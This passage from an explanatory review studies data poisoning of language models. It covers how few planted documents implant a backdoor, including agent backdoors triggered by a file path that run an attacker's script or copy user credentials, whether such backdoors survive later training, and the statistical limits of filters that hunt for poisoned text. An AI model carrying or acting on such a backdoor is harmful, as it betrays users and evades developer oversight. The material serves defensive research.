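The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after a certain number of planted documents and almost regardless of how much clean text had come in between.

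### Other payloads, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, because gibberish is easy to teach. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned samples seen, and runs with very different poisoning rates had nearly the same success after the same number of poisoned samples.

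Models train on batches of examples and adjust their weights once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so that extra poisoned samples within one update help less.

In another test, they fed entirely poisoned batches to versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost at the end. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, or about 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. The number of poisoned samples needed again did not depend on how much clean text the model had been trained on, but it was far above 250, partly because concentrating the samples in a few batches is very inefficient.

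Fine-tuning is the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German payload, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

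"Near-constant" is accurate for fine-tuning. The researchers looked for simple formulas that fitted their results, and in the fine-tuning formulas the required count grows roughly as log log n, the logarithm of a logarithm. By the Llama formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four poisoned examples to the number needed for a given success rate. The formula for the Pythia experiments does not depend on n. The researchers point out that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be unwise to extrapolate these to much larger corpora.

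### What later training removes

These counts are for installing a backdoor, but a developer goes on training the model afterwards. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, attack success fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models that all began with nearly perfect attack success, but they found no clear pattern.

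Fine-tuning was more effective. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, 250 planted documents left no measurable backdoor after post-training at any of three model sizes.

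The 250 documents gave a raw model one simple behaviour, which doesn't establish that 250 would compromise a finished product. An attacker who wants a more complicated behaviour, or one that survives months of further training, probably needs more, and nobody has yet measured whether that larger number also stays constant as models grow.

### Replications and challenges in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on a more harmful payload, in which an agent copies the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reaches a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed, and success became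 common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data didn't predict success, and 750 poisoned examples were not enough even when they made up 49% of the dataset.

This supports counting poisoned documents rather than measuring their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. It also shows that the number needed isn't always 250. The threshold wasn't sharp, since four runs at one setting that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

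Clean data did make the backdoors more selective. Of the 36 installed backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned than clean examples met that limit. The others had learned the payload but not the condition, which makes them much easier to detect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which adding clean data created a backdoor instead of diluting one. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered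 in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

Their explanation is that the task and the trigger name always occur together in the poisoned examples. If a model is trained only on those, nothing in the data links the hidden trait to the name rather than to the task of continuing a list. Clean examples of the same task without the name make that distinction learnable. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, attack success rose from zero with no poison to a peak of 59% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell to zero when all of it was. The poisoning rate therefore doesn't rank these attacks by strength, since a higher rate can produce a weaker backdoor.

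The same clean data also makes the attack harder to detect. When the dataset grows from 5,000 to 105,000 examples with k fixed at 5,000, the bound on total relative entropy falls by a factor of 21.

The effect depends on the clean examples resembling the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any particular attack, so these fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining. The attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment with a different payload, 600 poisoned examples in a large clean dataset produced the hidden behaviour in 77% of triggered responses, but 100 in a dataset of the same total size produced it in 8%.

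A third set of experiments used fixed percentages, but its results allow a rough check of the count rule. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favours one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. They then measured how often a model preferred the favoured company. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed rate the larger models trained on more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on similar amounts, about 260,000 and 280,000 tokens. The preference rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. With ten times as much poison in each, it rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effects were close within each pair even though the rates differed tenfold.

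Other pairs match less well. The 150-million-parameter model gained 16.0 points from about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained 11.2 from about 520,000. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than the poisoning rate does, but not perfectly. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models.

Graf and colleagues also estimated that a comment posted on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a filtered training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the corpus.

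### Why dilution might matter so little

The near-constant count has no accepted explanation. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial one, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, and the trigger is a shift of strength α in one direction. The poisoned fraction of one class is π.

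If the neuron can only add up fixed features of its input, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poison a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a new feature, it learns one that detects the trigger. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on images, small networks that could learn features also needed weaker triggers.

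This explains how learning can soften the effect of dilution, but the poisoning rate still matters in the theory, whereas Souly and colleagues saw no such dependence in pretraining. The theory also assumes training on the whole distribution rather than a finite sample, so it doesn't include the number of documents and can't explain why about 250 examples would be enough.

### 250 against 16,000

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model make about 260 million documents. The square root of that is about 16,000, and the backdoor needed 250 documents, which is 64 times fewer. The assumed length doesn't matter much, because halving it to 500 tokens raises the square root only to about 23,000.

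The table does the same for the other standard corpora in the experiment, and for a hypothetical one of 15 trillion tokens. The last column is for planted documents that look just like honest ones on a single topic. It gives the rarest topic for which the bound guarantees that any test's error rates add up to at least 0.9 when there are 250 planted documents.

| Model | Tokens | Documents n | √n | √n divided by 250 | Rarest topic, as a share of clean documents |
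|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | 3,500 | 14 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 6,300 | 25 | 1 in 14 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 11,800 | 47 | 1 in 46 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 16,100 | 64 | 1 in 84 |
| Hypothetical | 15 trillion | 15 billion | 122,000 | 490 | 1 in 4,800 |

If a backdoor still needs only 250 documents as the corpus grows, the gap widens as √n. The divergence the bound allows the attacker grows even faster, in proportion to n, so in a corpus twice as large, 250 documents can be about twice as unusual and still be as hard for any test to detect. The last row assumes that the count stays constant far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

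The documents that Souly and colleagues planted would be easy to detect by this standard. They contained a fixed marker followed by hundreds of random tokens, which clean text almost never does, so their divergence from clean text is large enough to put the limit √(n/χ²) below one document. The experiments showed that 250 documents can teach a model the behaviour. According to the calculation, no test could reliably detect that many if they were similar enough to clean text. No experiment here has taught a model a backdoor using documents that hard to detect, and such documents may well be worse at teaching one.

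In fine-tuning, a backdoor can require more poisoned examples than the square root of the dataset size, which makes it easier for the developer to detect. The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which is more than the square root of 1,000 (about 32) but less than the square root of 100,000 (about 316). In the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, the attack needed around 1,000 poisoned examples, while the whole dataset never exceeded about 6,400, whose square root is 80. When an attacker needs ten or twenty times √n, the developer can detect the poison with a simple comparison of overall statistics, provided that the developer has a clean reference and measures a feature that the poison changes.

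### Why the poisoning rate is a poor measure of risk

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, the number of poisoned documents k would grow in proportion to the corpus size n and would exceed √n above one million documents. In a corpus of 260 million documents, the attacker would have to plant 260,000, about sixteen times the square root, and the poisoning would become easier to detect as the corpus grew. If the number needed is constant, a larger corpus makes the poisoning harder to detect from overall statistics, because the poisoned fraction falls towards zero while the backdoor works as well as before.

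A fixed tolerance such as "less than 0.001% poison" therefore becomes looser as the corpus grows. In 12 million documents, it would allow 120 planted ones, probably too few for the gibberish backdoor. In 260 million, it would allow 2,600, more than ten times as many as that backdoor needs.

The poisoning rate does matter for another kind of harm, which is worse predictions on ordinary clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured this harm with no backdoor involved. Compared with an unpoisoned model of the same design, perplexity rose roughly as a power of the poisoning rate, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. The paper tested higher rates than backdoor studies do. If the relationship also holds at very low rates, a fixed number of planted documents does less general damage as the corpus grows, and a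 developer who watches only the quality of ordinary output becomes less likely to notice them.

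## Finding a handful of odd documents in a very large corpus

A few documents can be extremely odd without noticeably changing the average anomaly score of a corpus. Suppose a filter scores every document, scaled so that clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker plants 250 documents that each score 10 in a corpus of 260 million. They raise the total score by 2,500, but the total for 260 million clean documents varies by about 16,000 by chance, so the developer can't detect them from the average. But if clean scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is probably just under 6, so a developer who sorts the documents by score will find all 250 planted ones at the top.

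A careful attacker would avoid such high scores. Detection is difficult when planted documents score higher than clean ones on average but the two ranges overlap. Statisticians have worked out how large the difference in averages has to be before any test of the scores can detect it.

### The detection boundary

In the standard model, called a sparse mixture, every clean score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A planted document's score has the same spread but a mean of μ, the shift. The theory expresses the number of planted documents and the shift in terms of the corpus size:

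k = n^(1 − b) and μ = √(2r ln n)

The exponent b measures rarity. There are √n planted documents at b = ½ and only one at b = 1. The parameter r measures strength. At r = 1, the average planted score roughly equals the highest of n clean scores.

The statistician Yuri Ingster first solved this problem in the 1990s. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, give the solution as a boundary:

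r = b − ½ when ½ < b ≤ ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − b))² when ¾ < b < 1

As n grows, the best test's error rates both go to zero if r is above the boundary, and every test approaches random guessing if r is below it.

The first formula is the square root limit again. The chi-square divergence between the planted and clean scores is e^(μ²) − 1. Putting this into the bound for a corpus gives

total relative entropy ≤ (k²/n) · (e^(μ²) − 1) ≈ n^(1 − 2b + 2r),

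which goes to zero when r is less than b − ½. Most of this divergence comes from scores near 2μ, and that is where Donoho and Jin found the best evidence. Planted documents are most common near μ, but so many clean documents score that high that a few extra make no visible difference. Near 2μ both kinds are rare, but the planted ones make up a much larger share.

When b is above ¾, the planted documents are so rare that, with the shift μ at the detection boundary, 2μ is higher than any score likely to occur. Detection then depends on the highest scores. The highest of k planted scores is about μ + √(2 ln k), and the highest of n clean scores is about √(2 ln n). The first is larger when √r + √(1 − b) is greater than 1, which gives the second formula.

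### Higher criticism

The best test in theory compares exact likelihoods, so the developer has to know k and μ in advance. The higher criticism test needs neither. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to all levels at once.

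Applied to a corpus, it works like this:

1. Convert each document's score into a p-value, the probability that a clean document would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest.
3. For each i up to n/2, compare the share of documents with p-values that small, i/n, with the share expected in a clean corpus, p₍ᵢ₎, by calculating √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
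4. Take the largest of these values and raise the alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Each value in step 3 is the number of surplus documents above some cut-off, in standard deviations. The alarm threshold has to be higher than for a single cut-off because the test picks the largest of many values. In simulations from *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), the threshold for 5% false alarms was 3.2 with 1,000 scores and only 3.3 with 125,000. Those figures leave out p-values below 1/n because a single extreme score can otherwise dominate the result. Including them raises the threshold for 1% false alarms from about 4 to about 10.

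Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary. Using only the highest score works equally well when b is at least ¾, but when b is smaller, and planted documents are therefore more numerous, it needs a larger shift than higher criticism does. Fisher's method, a classical way to combine many p-values, fails throughout this range because it adds up evidence from every document, and chance variation among the clean documents hides the contribution of the planted ones.

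### 250 documents in 260 million

For Souly and colleagues' 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million, b = 0.715. The first formula applies and gives r = 0.215, or a shift of about 2.9.

That figure is too optimistic for the developer. A clean document exceeds a cut-off of 5.5, which is close to the most informative region, with probability 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, so about 4.9 of the 260 million do. The table shows how many planted documents also exceed it, and how well a developer can detect them by counting the documents above the cut-off. The alarm level in each row roughly minimises the sum of the two error rates.

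| Shift μ | Clean documents above 5.5 | Planted documents above 5.5 | Alarm at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 6 documents | 37% | 43% |
| 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8 documents | 13% | 17% |
| 3.75 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 9 documents | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 12 documents | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Counting is only a little better than guessing at a shift of 2.9. A test that used every score would do somewhat better than this single cut-off, but reliable detection still requires a shift of roughly 3.5 to 4. Higher criticism needs a shift near the top of that range. At this cut-off, a shift of 3.5 gives an expected surplus of 2.6 standard deviations, below the alarm threshold of about 3.3, while a shift of 4 gives 7.5.

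The theoretical figure is so much lower for two reasons. First, the boundary marks the point where the surplus of high scores is about as large as the chance variation, but a reliable test needs the surplus to be several times larger. This difference doesn't matter in the limit, because above the boundary the ratio of surplus to chance variation grows without bound as n increases. Second, the theory ignores factors that change slowly with n. It treats the probability of a clean score above 5.5 as e^(−5.5²/2), which is about 14 times too high, and it also overestimates the number of high planted scores. With these approximations, a shift of 2.9 is on the boundary, with a surplus of 8.5 documents and a chance variation of 8.4. The true surplus is 1.2 and the true chance variation is 2.2.

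The limit can be a poor guide even for a very large corpus. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected surplus for a case slightly above the boundary, with r = 0.05 and b = ½. The surplus rose only from 1.6 standard deviations with a million scores to 2.3 with ten billion, which is still less than higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

Planted documents won't all have the same average score, and clean scores needn't be normal. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, found the boundary for a much wider class of distributions. For normal clean scores, suppose that the log-likelihood ratio of planted to clean at a score of u√(2 ln n) is about α(u) ln n. Detection is then possible if

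b < ½ + max over u of [α(u) − u² + ½ min(u², 1)],

provided that the maximum is positive. The formula checks every score level for one where the planted documents outnumber the chance variation in clean ones. If no clean documents are likely at that level, a single planted one is enough. For a fixed shift, α(u) is 2u√r − r, and the formula gives back both parts of the earlier boundary. Cai and Wu also proved that higher criticism remains optimal across this wider class, under mild conditions.

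Planted documents are easier to detect when their scores vary more. Cai and Wu quote an earlier result for planted scores with a variance of σ² instead of 1. At b = 0.715, doubling the variance lowers the boundary from a shift of 2.9 to about 1.5. If the standard deviation is about 1.9, the boundary falls to zero, so planted documents are detectable in the limit even if their average score matches that of clean ones. An attacker therefore has to consider the few oddest planted documents as well as the typical one.

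The scores of real clean documents can be far from normally distributed, which helps the attacker. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity, a common anomaly score, of passages that a model looks up while answering questions. On one set of questions, clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1. The malicious passages clustered around 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the extreme outliers were clean passages. A developer can still convert such scores to p-values, but estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ directly takes hundreds of millions of documents known to be clean.

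Reducing a document to one number may also discard evidence that it is poisoned. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, extends the detection boundary to items described by many measurements, and warns that there may be no single score that preserves all the information relevant to detection. Failing to detect poisoned documents with one score therefore doesn't show that they are undetectable.

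### Finding the documents takes a larger shift

At a shift of 4, the developer in the example can be almost certain that the corpus is poisoned. About 22 documents score above 5.5, and 17 of them are planted, so reading them would quickly confirm it. But the other 233 planted documents are hidden among millions of clean ones with similar scores.

Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, set out the boundaries for these harder tasks. Finding nearly all the planted documents, with few clean ones among those flagged, requires r > b. Finding exactly the planted documents and no others requires r > (1 + √(1 − b))². For 250 documents in 260 million, the three boundaries are

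- a shift of 2.9 to detect that there is poison;
- a shift of 5.3 to find nearly all of it with few mistakes;
- a shift of 9.5 to find all of it with no mistakes.

The last two figures are also limits for very large n. The developer would actually need a shift of about 6.4 to catch 95% of the planted documents while flagging only about 250 clean ones.

Gao and Stoev point out that repeated measurements can close such gaps. When b is ¾, averaging nine independent scores for each document would triple the shift, which is enough to go from barely detecting that odd documents exist to identifying exactly which ones they are. This would be hard with text, because two language models tend to assign low probability to the same documents, so their scores are far from independent.

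### What shift do real filters achieve?

A filter's published error rates can be used to make a rough estimate of the shift. For example, a filter with 5% false alarms has its cut-off at 1.64 in the normal model. If it catches half the planted documents, their average score must also be 1.64, so that is the shift. The estimate is rough because an experiment with a few hundred documents provides little information about the extreme scores that matter in a large corpus.

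Perplexity filters work well against carelessly written poison. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested one on fake news articles written by a language model to mislead an AI forecaster. The fakes were more predictable than real news, with a median perplexity of 2.9 against 8.9. At a 5% false alarm rate, the filter caught all of them. It caught 92% when a different model calculated the perplexity, which corresponds to a shift of about 3. Against more varied fakes it caught 31%, a shift of about 1.15. With a shift that small and 250 fakes in 260 million documents, the bound on total relative entropy means that no test of the scores could get the sum of its error rates below 0.98.

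Poisoned training data can be even harder for these filters to catch. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a perplexity threshold that caught 15% of poisoned step-by-step reasoning examples also flagged 18% of clean ones. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for honest ones. In both cases, filtering out text with unusually high perplexity would mostly remove clean text.

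Developers also filter for quality. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted documents in pretraining data without trying to make them inconspicuous, and a standard quality classifier rated them all low quality. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran three published poisoning attacks through reconstructions of the filtering pipelines behind well-known training corpora. Poisoned documents survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts, and sometimes at higher rates. A rare-word trigger made some documents stand out to a perplexity filter, but the published pipelines don't include such a filter.

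Zhang and colleagues also tested Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers. The test shows what the filters respond to, although the service isn't a backdoor attack. About two thirds of the code samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public code-filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, a shift of about 0.1. One learned quality classifier scored the service's text higher than ordinary web text.

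Another approach is to estimate each training example's influence on the model's answers. *f-INE* (2025) ranked the examples in a small instruction dataset that someone had poisoned to make a model more negative about Joe Biden. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method. If poison is a small part of the data, this result corresponds to a shift of about 1.1. The ranking used test questions about Biden, so a developer would already have to suspect the topic.

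A language model can also read each example and judge whether it is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge and a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with a fixed, odd trigger word, with false alarm rates of 6% for the judge and 0% for the word filter. They then tested both on data that trains a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, but never mentions that subject. The word filter caught 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples and flagged 3.6% of clean ones. The judge caught about 1% or less and flagged 7.8% of clean ones. Even when given a full description of the attack, the judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

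### Older methods looked for a large minority

Early defences searched for poisoned examples using the model's internal representations of its training data. Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, finds the direction in which these representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Activation clustering, from the same year, divides the representations into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Researchers developed both methods mainly for image classifiers, where poison often made up several per cent of a class.

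If 5% of examples are poisoned and shifted by 4 standard deviations in some direction, they raise the variance in that direction by about 76%. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, the same shift raises the variance by only 0.0015%, about a sixth of the chance variation in the estimate. A method based on unusual variance then has the same problem as one based on the average.

Draganov and colleagues applied both methods and two others to their fine-tuning data, using representations from a separate text-embedding model. GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on the data left after filtering, still named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of test answers. The test was hard for methods that look for a minority because the whole dataset was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare with. But in a backdoor version where half the examples were clean, a fully informed judge still failed to stop the attack.

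### What a 0.1% false alarm rate costs

A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents out of 260 million. Even if it also caught all 250 planted ones, only about one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than two years of full-time work. Even a good filter produces more false alarms than true ones when its target is very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

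The table shows results at other false alarm rates for shifts of 1.15 (as with the more varied fake news) and 4.

| False alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Planted documents caught, shift 1.15 | Planted documents caught, shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 million | 78 | 248 |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 30 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 7 | 205 |
| 0.001% | 2,600 | 0.2 | 99 |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 0.04 | 56 |

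Experiments on filters are usually too small to measure the rates in the lower rows. In one control test by Draganov and colleagues, a model judge with a detailed description of the attack removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and none of 1,035 clean ones. We can only conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below about 0.29%, which could still mean 750,000 false alarms in a corpus of 260 million documents.

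The base-rate problem matters less to a developer who deletes everything the filter flags, because the developer doesn't need to know which of the deleted documents were poisoned. At a shift of 4 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, deletion removes a thousandth of the corpus and leaves 45 planted documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. At a shift of 1.15, reducing the planted documents to 100 would mean deleting 48 million clean ones, or about 18% of the corpus.

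Deletion can also remove a large share of certain kinds of legitimate text. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the Poison Fountain text the pipelines removed had failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

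## Triggers made of ordinary words and topics

A semantic trigger, such as a company's name, is harder for a filter to detect than a rare string of odd characters. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found that backdoors triggered by the names of well-known people and fictional characters can survive several data filters applied together.

But a developer can also count the documents that mention the trigger. Every planted document that mentions it adds one to that count, however ordinary the document looks.

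### Counting the documents that mention the trigger

Suppose a fraction p of clean documents contain the trigger. A clean corpus of n documents then has np of them on average. If documents are independent and the trigger is fairly rare, the standard deviation is about √(np). An attacker who plants k documents containing the trigger raises the count by almost k, which in standard deviations is

k / √(np).

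So the count reveals the poisoning reliably only if k is well above √(np). When planted documents look just like honest ones that contain the trigger, the chi-square bound gives the same threshold, so no other test can do much better.

A corpus of 100 million documents might include 250 planted ones that contain a trigger. If one clean document in a million also contains it, the clean count is about 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the planted documents raise the count by 25 standard deviations. If one in 10,000 does, the clean count is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and the planted documents raise it by only 2.5 standard deviations. A developer who already suspected that trigger could then get the false-positive and false-negative rates down to about 11% each.

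Usually the developer doesn't know the trigger and has to count how often each of many candidates appears. Among a million topics in a clean corpus, about 6,200 would exceed their expected counts by 2.5 standard deviations by chance, and a real trigger would be hard to pick out among that many. Raising the threshold to 5 standard deviations cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.3.

| Clean documents with the trigger | Expected number | Excess from 250 planted, in standard deviations | False alarms and misses, each, if the trigger is known | Misses when searching a million topics |
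|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 25 | almost none | almost none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 11% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 35% | almost all |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 45% | almost all |

Having to search for the trigger makes detection harder, but by less than the table may suggest. With 250 planted documents, a developer who knows the trigger can keep both error rates at 5% as long as the trigger appears in no more than about one clean document in 17,000. A developer who searches a million topics with a threshold of 5 can keep misses at 5% as long as the trigger appears in no more than about one clean document in 70,000. Adding all half a trillion pairs of those topics to the search would raise the threshold only to about 7.

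Two unrelated topics that each appear in one document in 1,000 appear together in one in a million, so 250 documents about both would be easy to detect. An attacker who narrows a trigger to keep the backdoor from firing by accident therefore makes the planted documents easier to detect.

The same reasoning applies to the payload. Many web pages mention a given company, but very few also tell the reader to run a script from one particular address. If all the planted documents do both, the relevant frequency is how often the two appear together, which may be close to zero in clean text.

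However, copying among legitimate pages weakens the test. If mentions of a topic come in groups of ten copies of the same article, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √10, and an excess of 25 standard deviations shrinks to about 8. Topics also surge for ordinary reasons, so a company that has just been in the news will fail the test even if nobody has planted anything.

### What an ordinary trigger costs the attacker

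A common trigger makes planted documents harder to count, but it also appears in more clean documents, which counteract the planted ones. In the example with a trigger in one document in 10,000, the training data contains 10,000 clean documents with the trigger but no payload, and 250 planted documents with both. A model that reproduced these frequencies would respond to the trigger with the payload about 2.4% of the time. If the trigger appeared in one document in a million, the figure would be 71%.

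The attacker can't easily avoid this trade-off. For planted documents to make up half of those containing the trigger, k has to equal np, the number expected to contain it naturally, which raises the count by √(np) standard deviations. For the trigger that appears in one document in 10,000, the attacker would have to plant 10,000 documents, raising the count by 100 standard deviations.

Models use context as well as frequencies, so a news article about a company probably has little influence on how an agent handles a file path. How much clean documents matter depends on how closely they resemble the situations in which the attacker wants the payload. Still, some evidence suggests that competition from clean documents is a real problem. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), which tested attacks on models that predict the movement of vehicles, found that triggers worked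 best when they relied on rare patterns in the data. *Winter Soldier* used secret prompts unlike anything in the training data to avoid interference from clean text.

A second drawback is leakage, where the payload appears on inputs that only resemble the trigger. How far a backdoor leaks seems to depend on the kind of trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a trigger that cited a section of an internet standard. Tests with 42 different phrases suggested that the model had learned something narrower than the general pattern first hypothesized (for example, any technical authority followed by a section number).

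Broader traits spread more across domains. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to show a trait in one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. After a standard transformation, the rates inside and outside the training domain fell roughly on a straight line across training settings, and different model families shared the same line. Lower learning rates or shorter training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trait in its own domain. Training only some of a model's layers could change the slope, but an attacker who only plants documents doesn't control which layers are trained. These experiments had no trigger, so they bear on leakage only indirectly. If triggered behaviour follows the same pattern, an attacker would struggle to get a strong payload without some leakage.

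A common trigger is also more likely to appear in ordinary testing and could set off the backdoor before the model is released.

### An agent backdoor triggered by a file path

Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary trigger with a rare one through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture and 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, training it first on about 144,000 example answers, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks.

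The ordinary trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", and the rare one was a string of unusual punctuation marks. Both had the same payload, running the attacker's script. The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests, with 32 tries per request. They counted an attack as successful if at least one try contained the payload, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

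The table gives average results after all three clean stages, with the range across three random seeds in brackets.

| Parameters | Path: at least one of 32 tries | Path: each try | Rare string: at least one of 32 tries | Rare string: each try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
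| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

These figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing the planted documents. With the other, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the rare string.

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, though the ranges are wide and the largest model is small by current standards. The rare-string successes were concentrated in certain requests. Only 10.5% of requests produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, whereas 44% would have if each try had independently had a 1.8% chance.

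The tests behind the 92.7% and 10.5% figures differed in their requests as well as their triggers, so part of the gap may come from the requests. The researchers tested the path in requests to set something up, where running an installation script is a plausible response. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything.

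Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the path trigger's success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The researchers think the rate started low because the raw model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After pretraining, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three seeds, so a developer who tested only the raw model might have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

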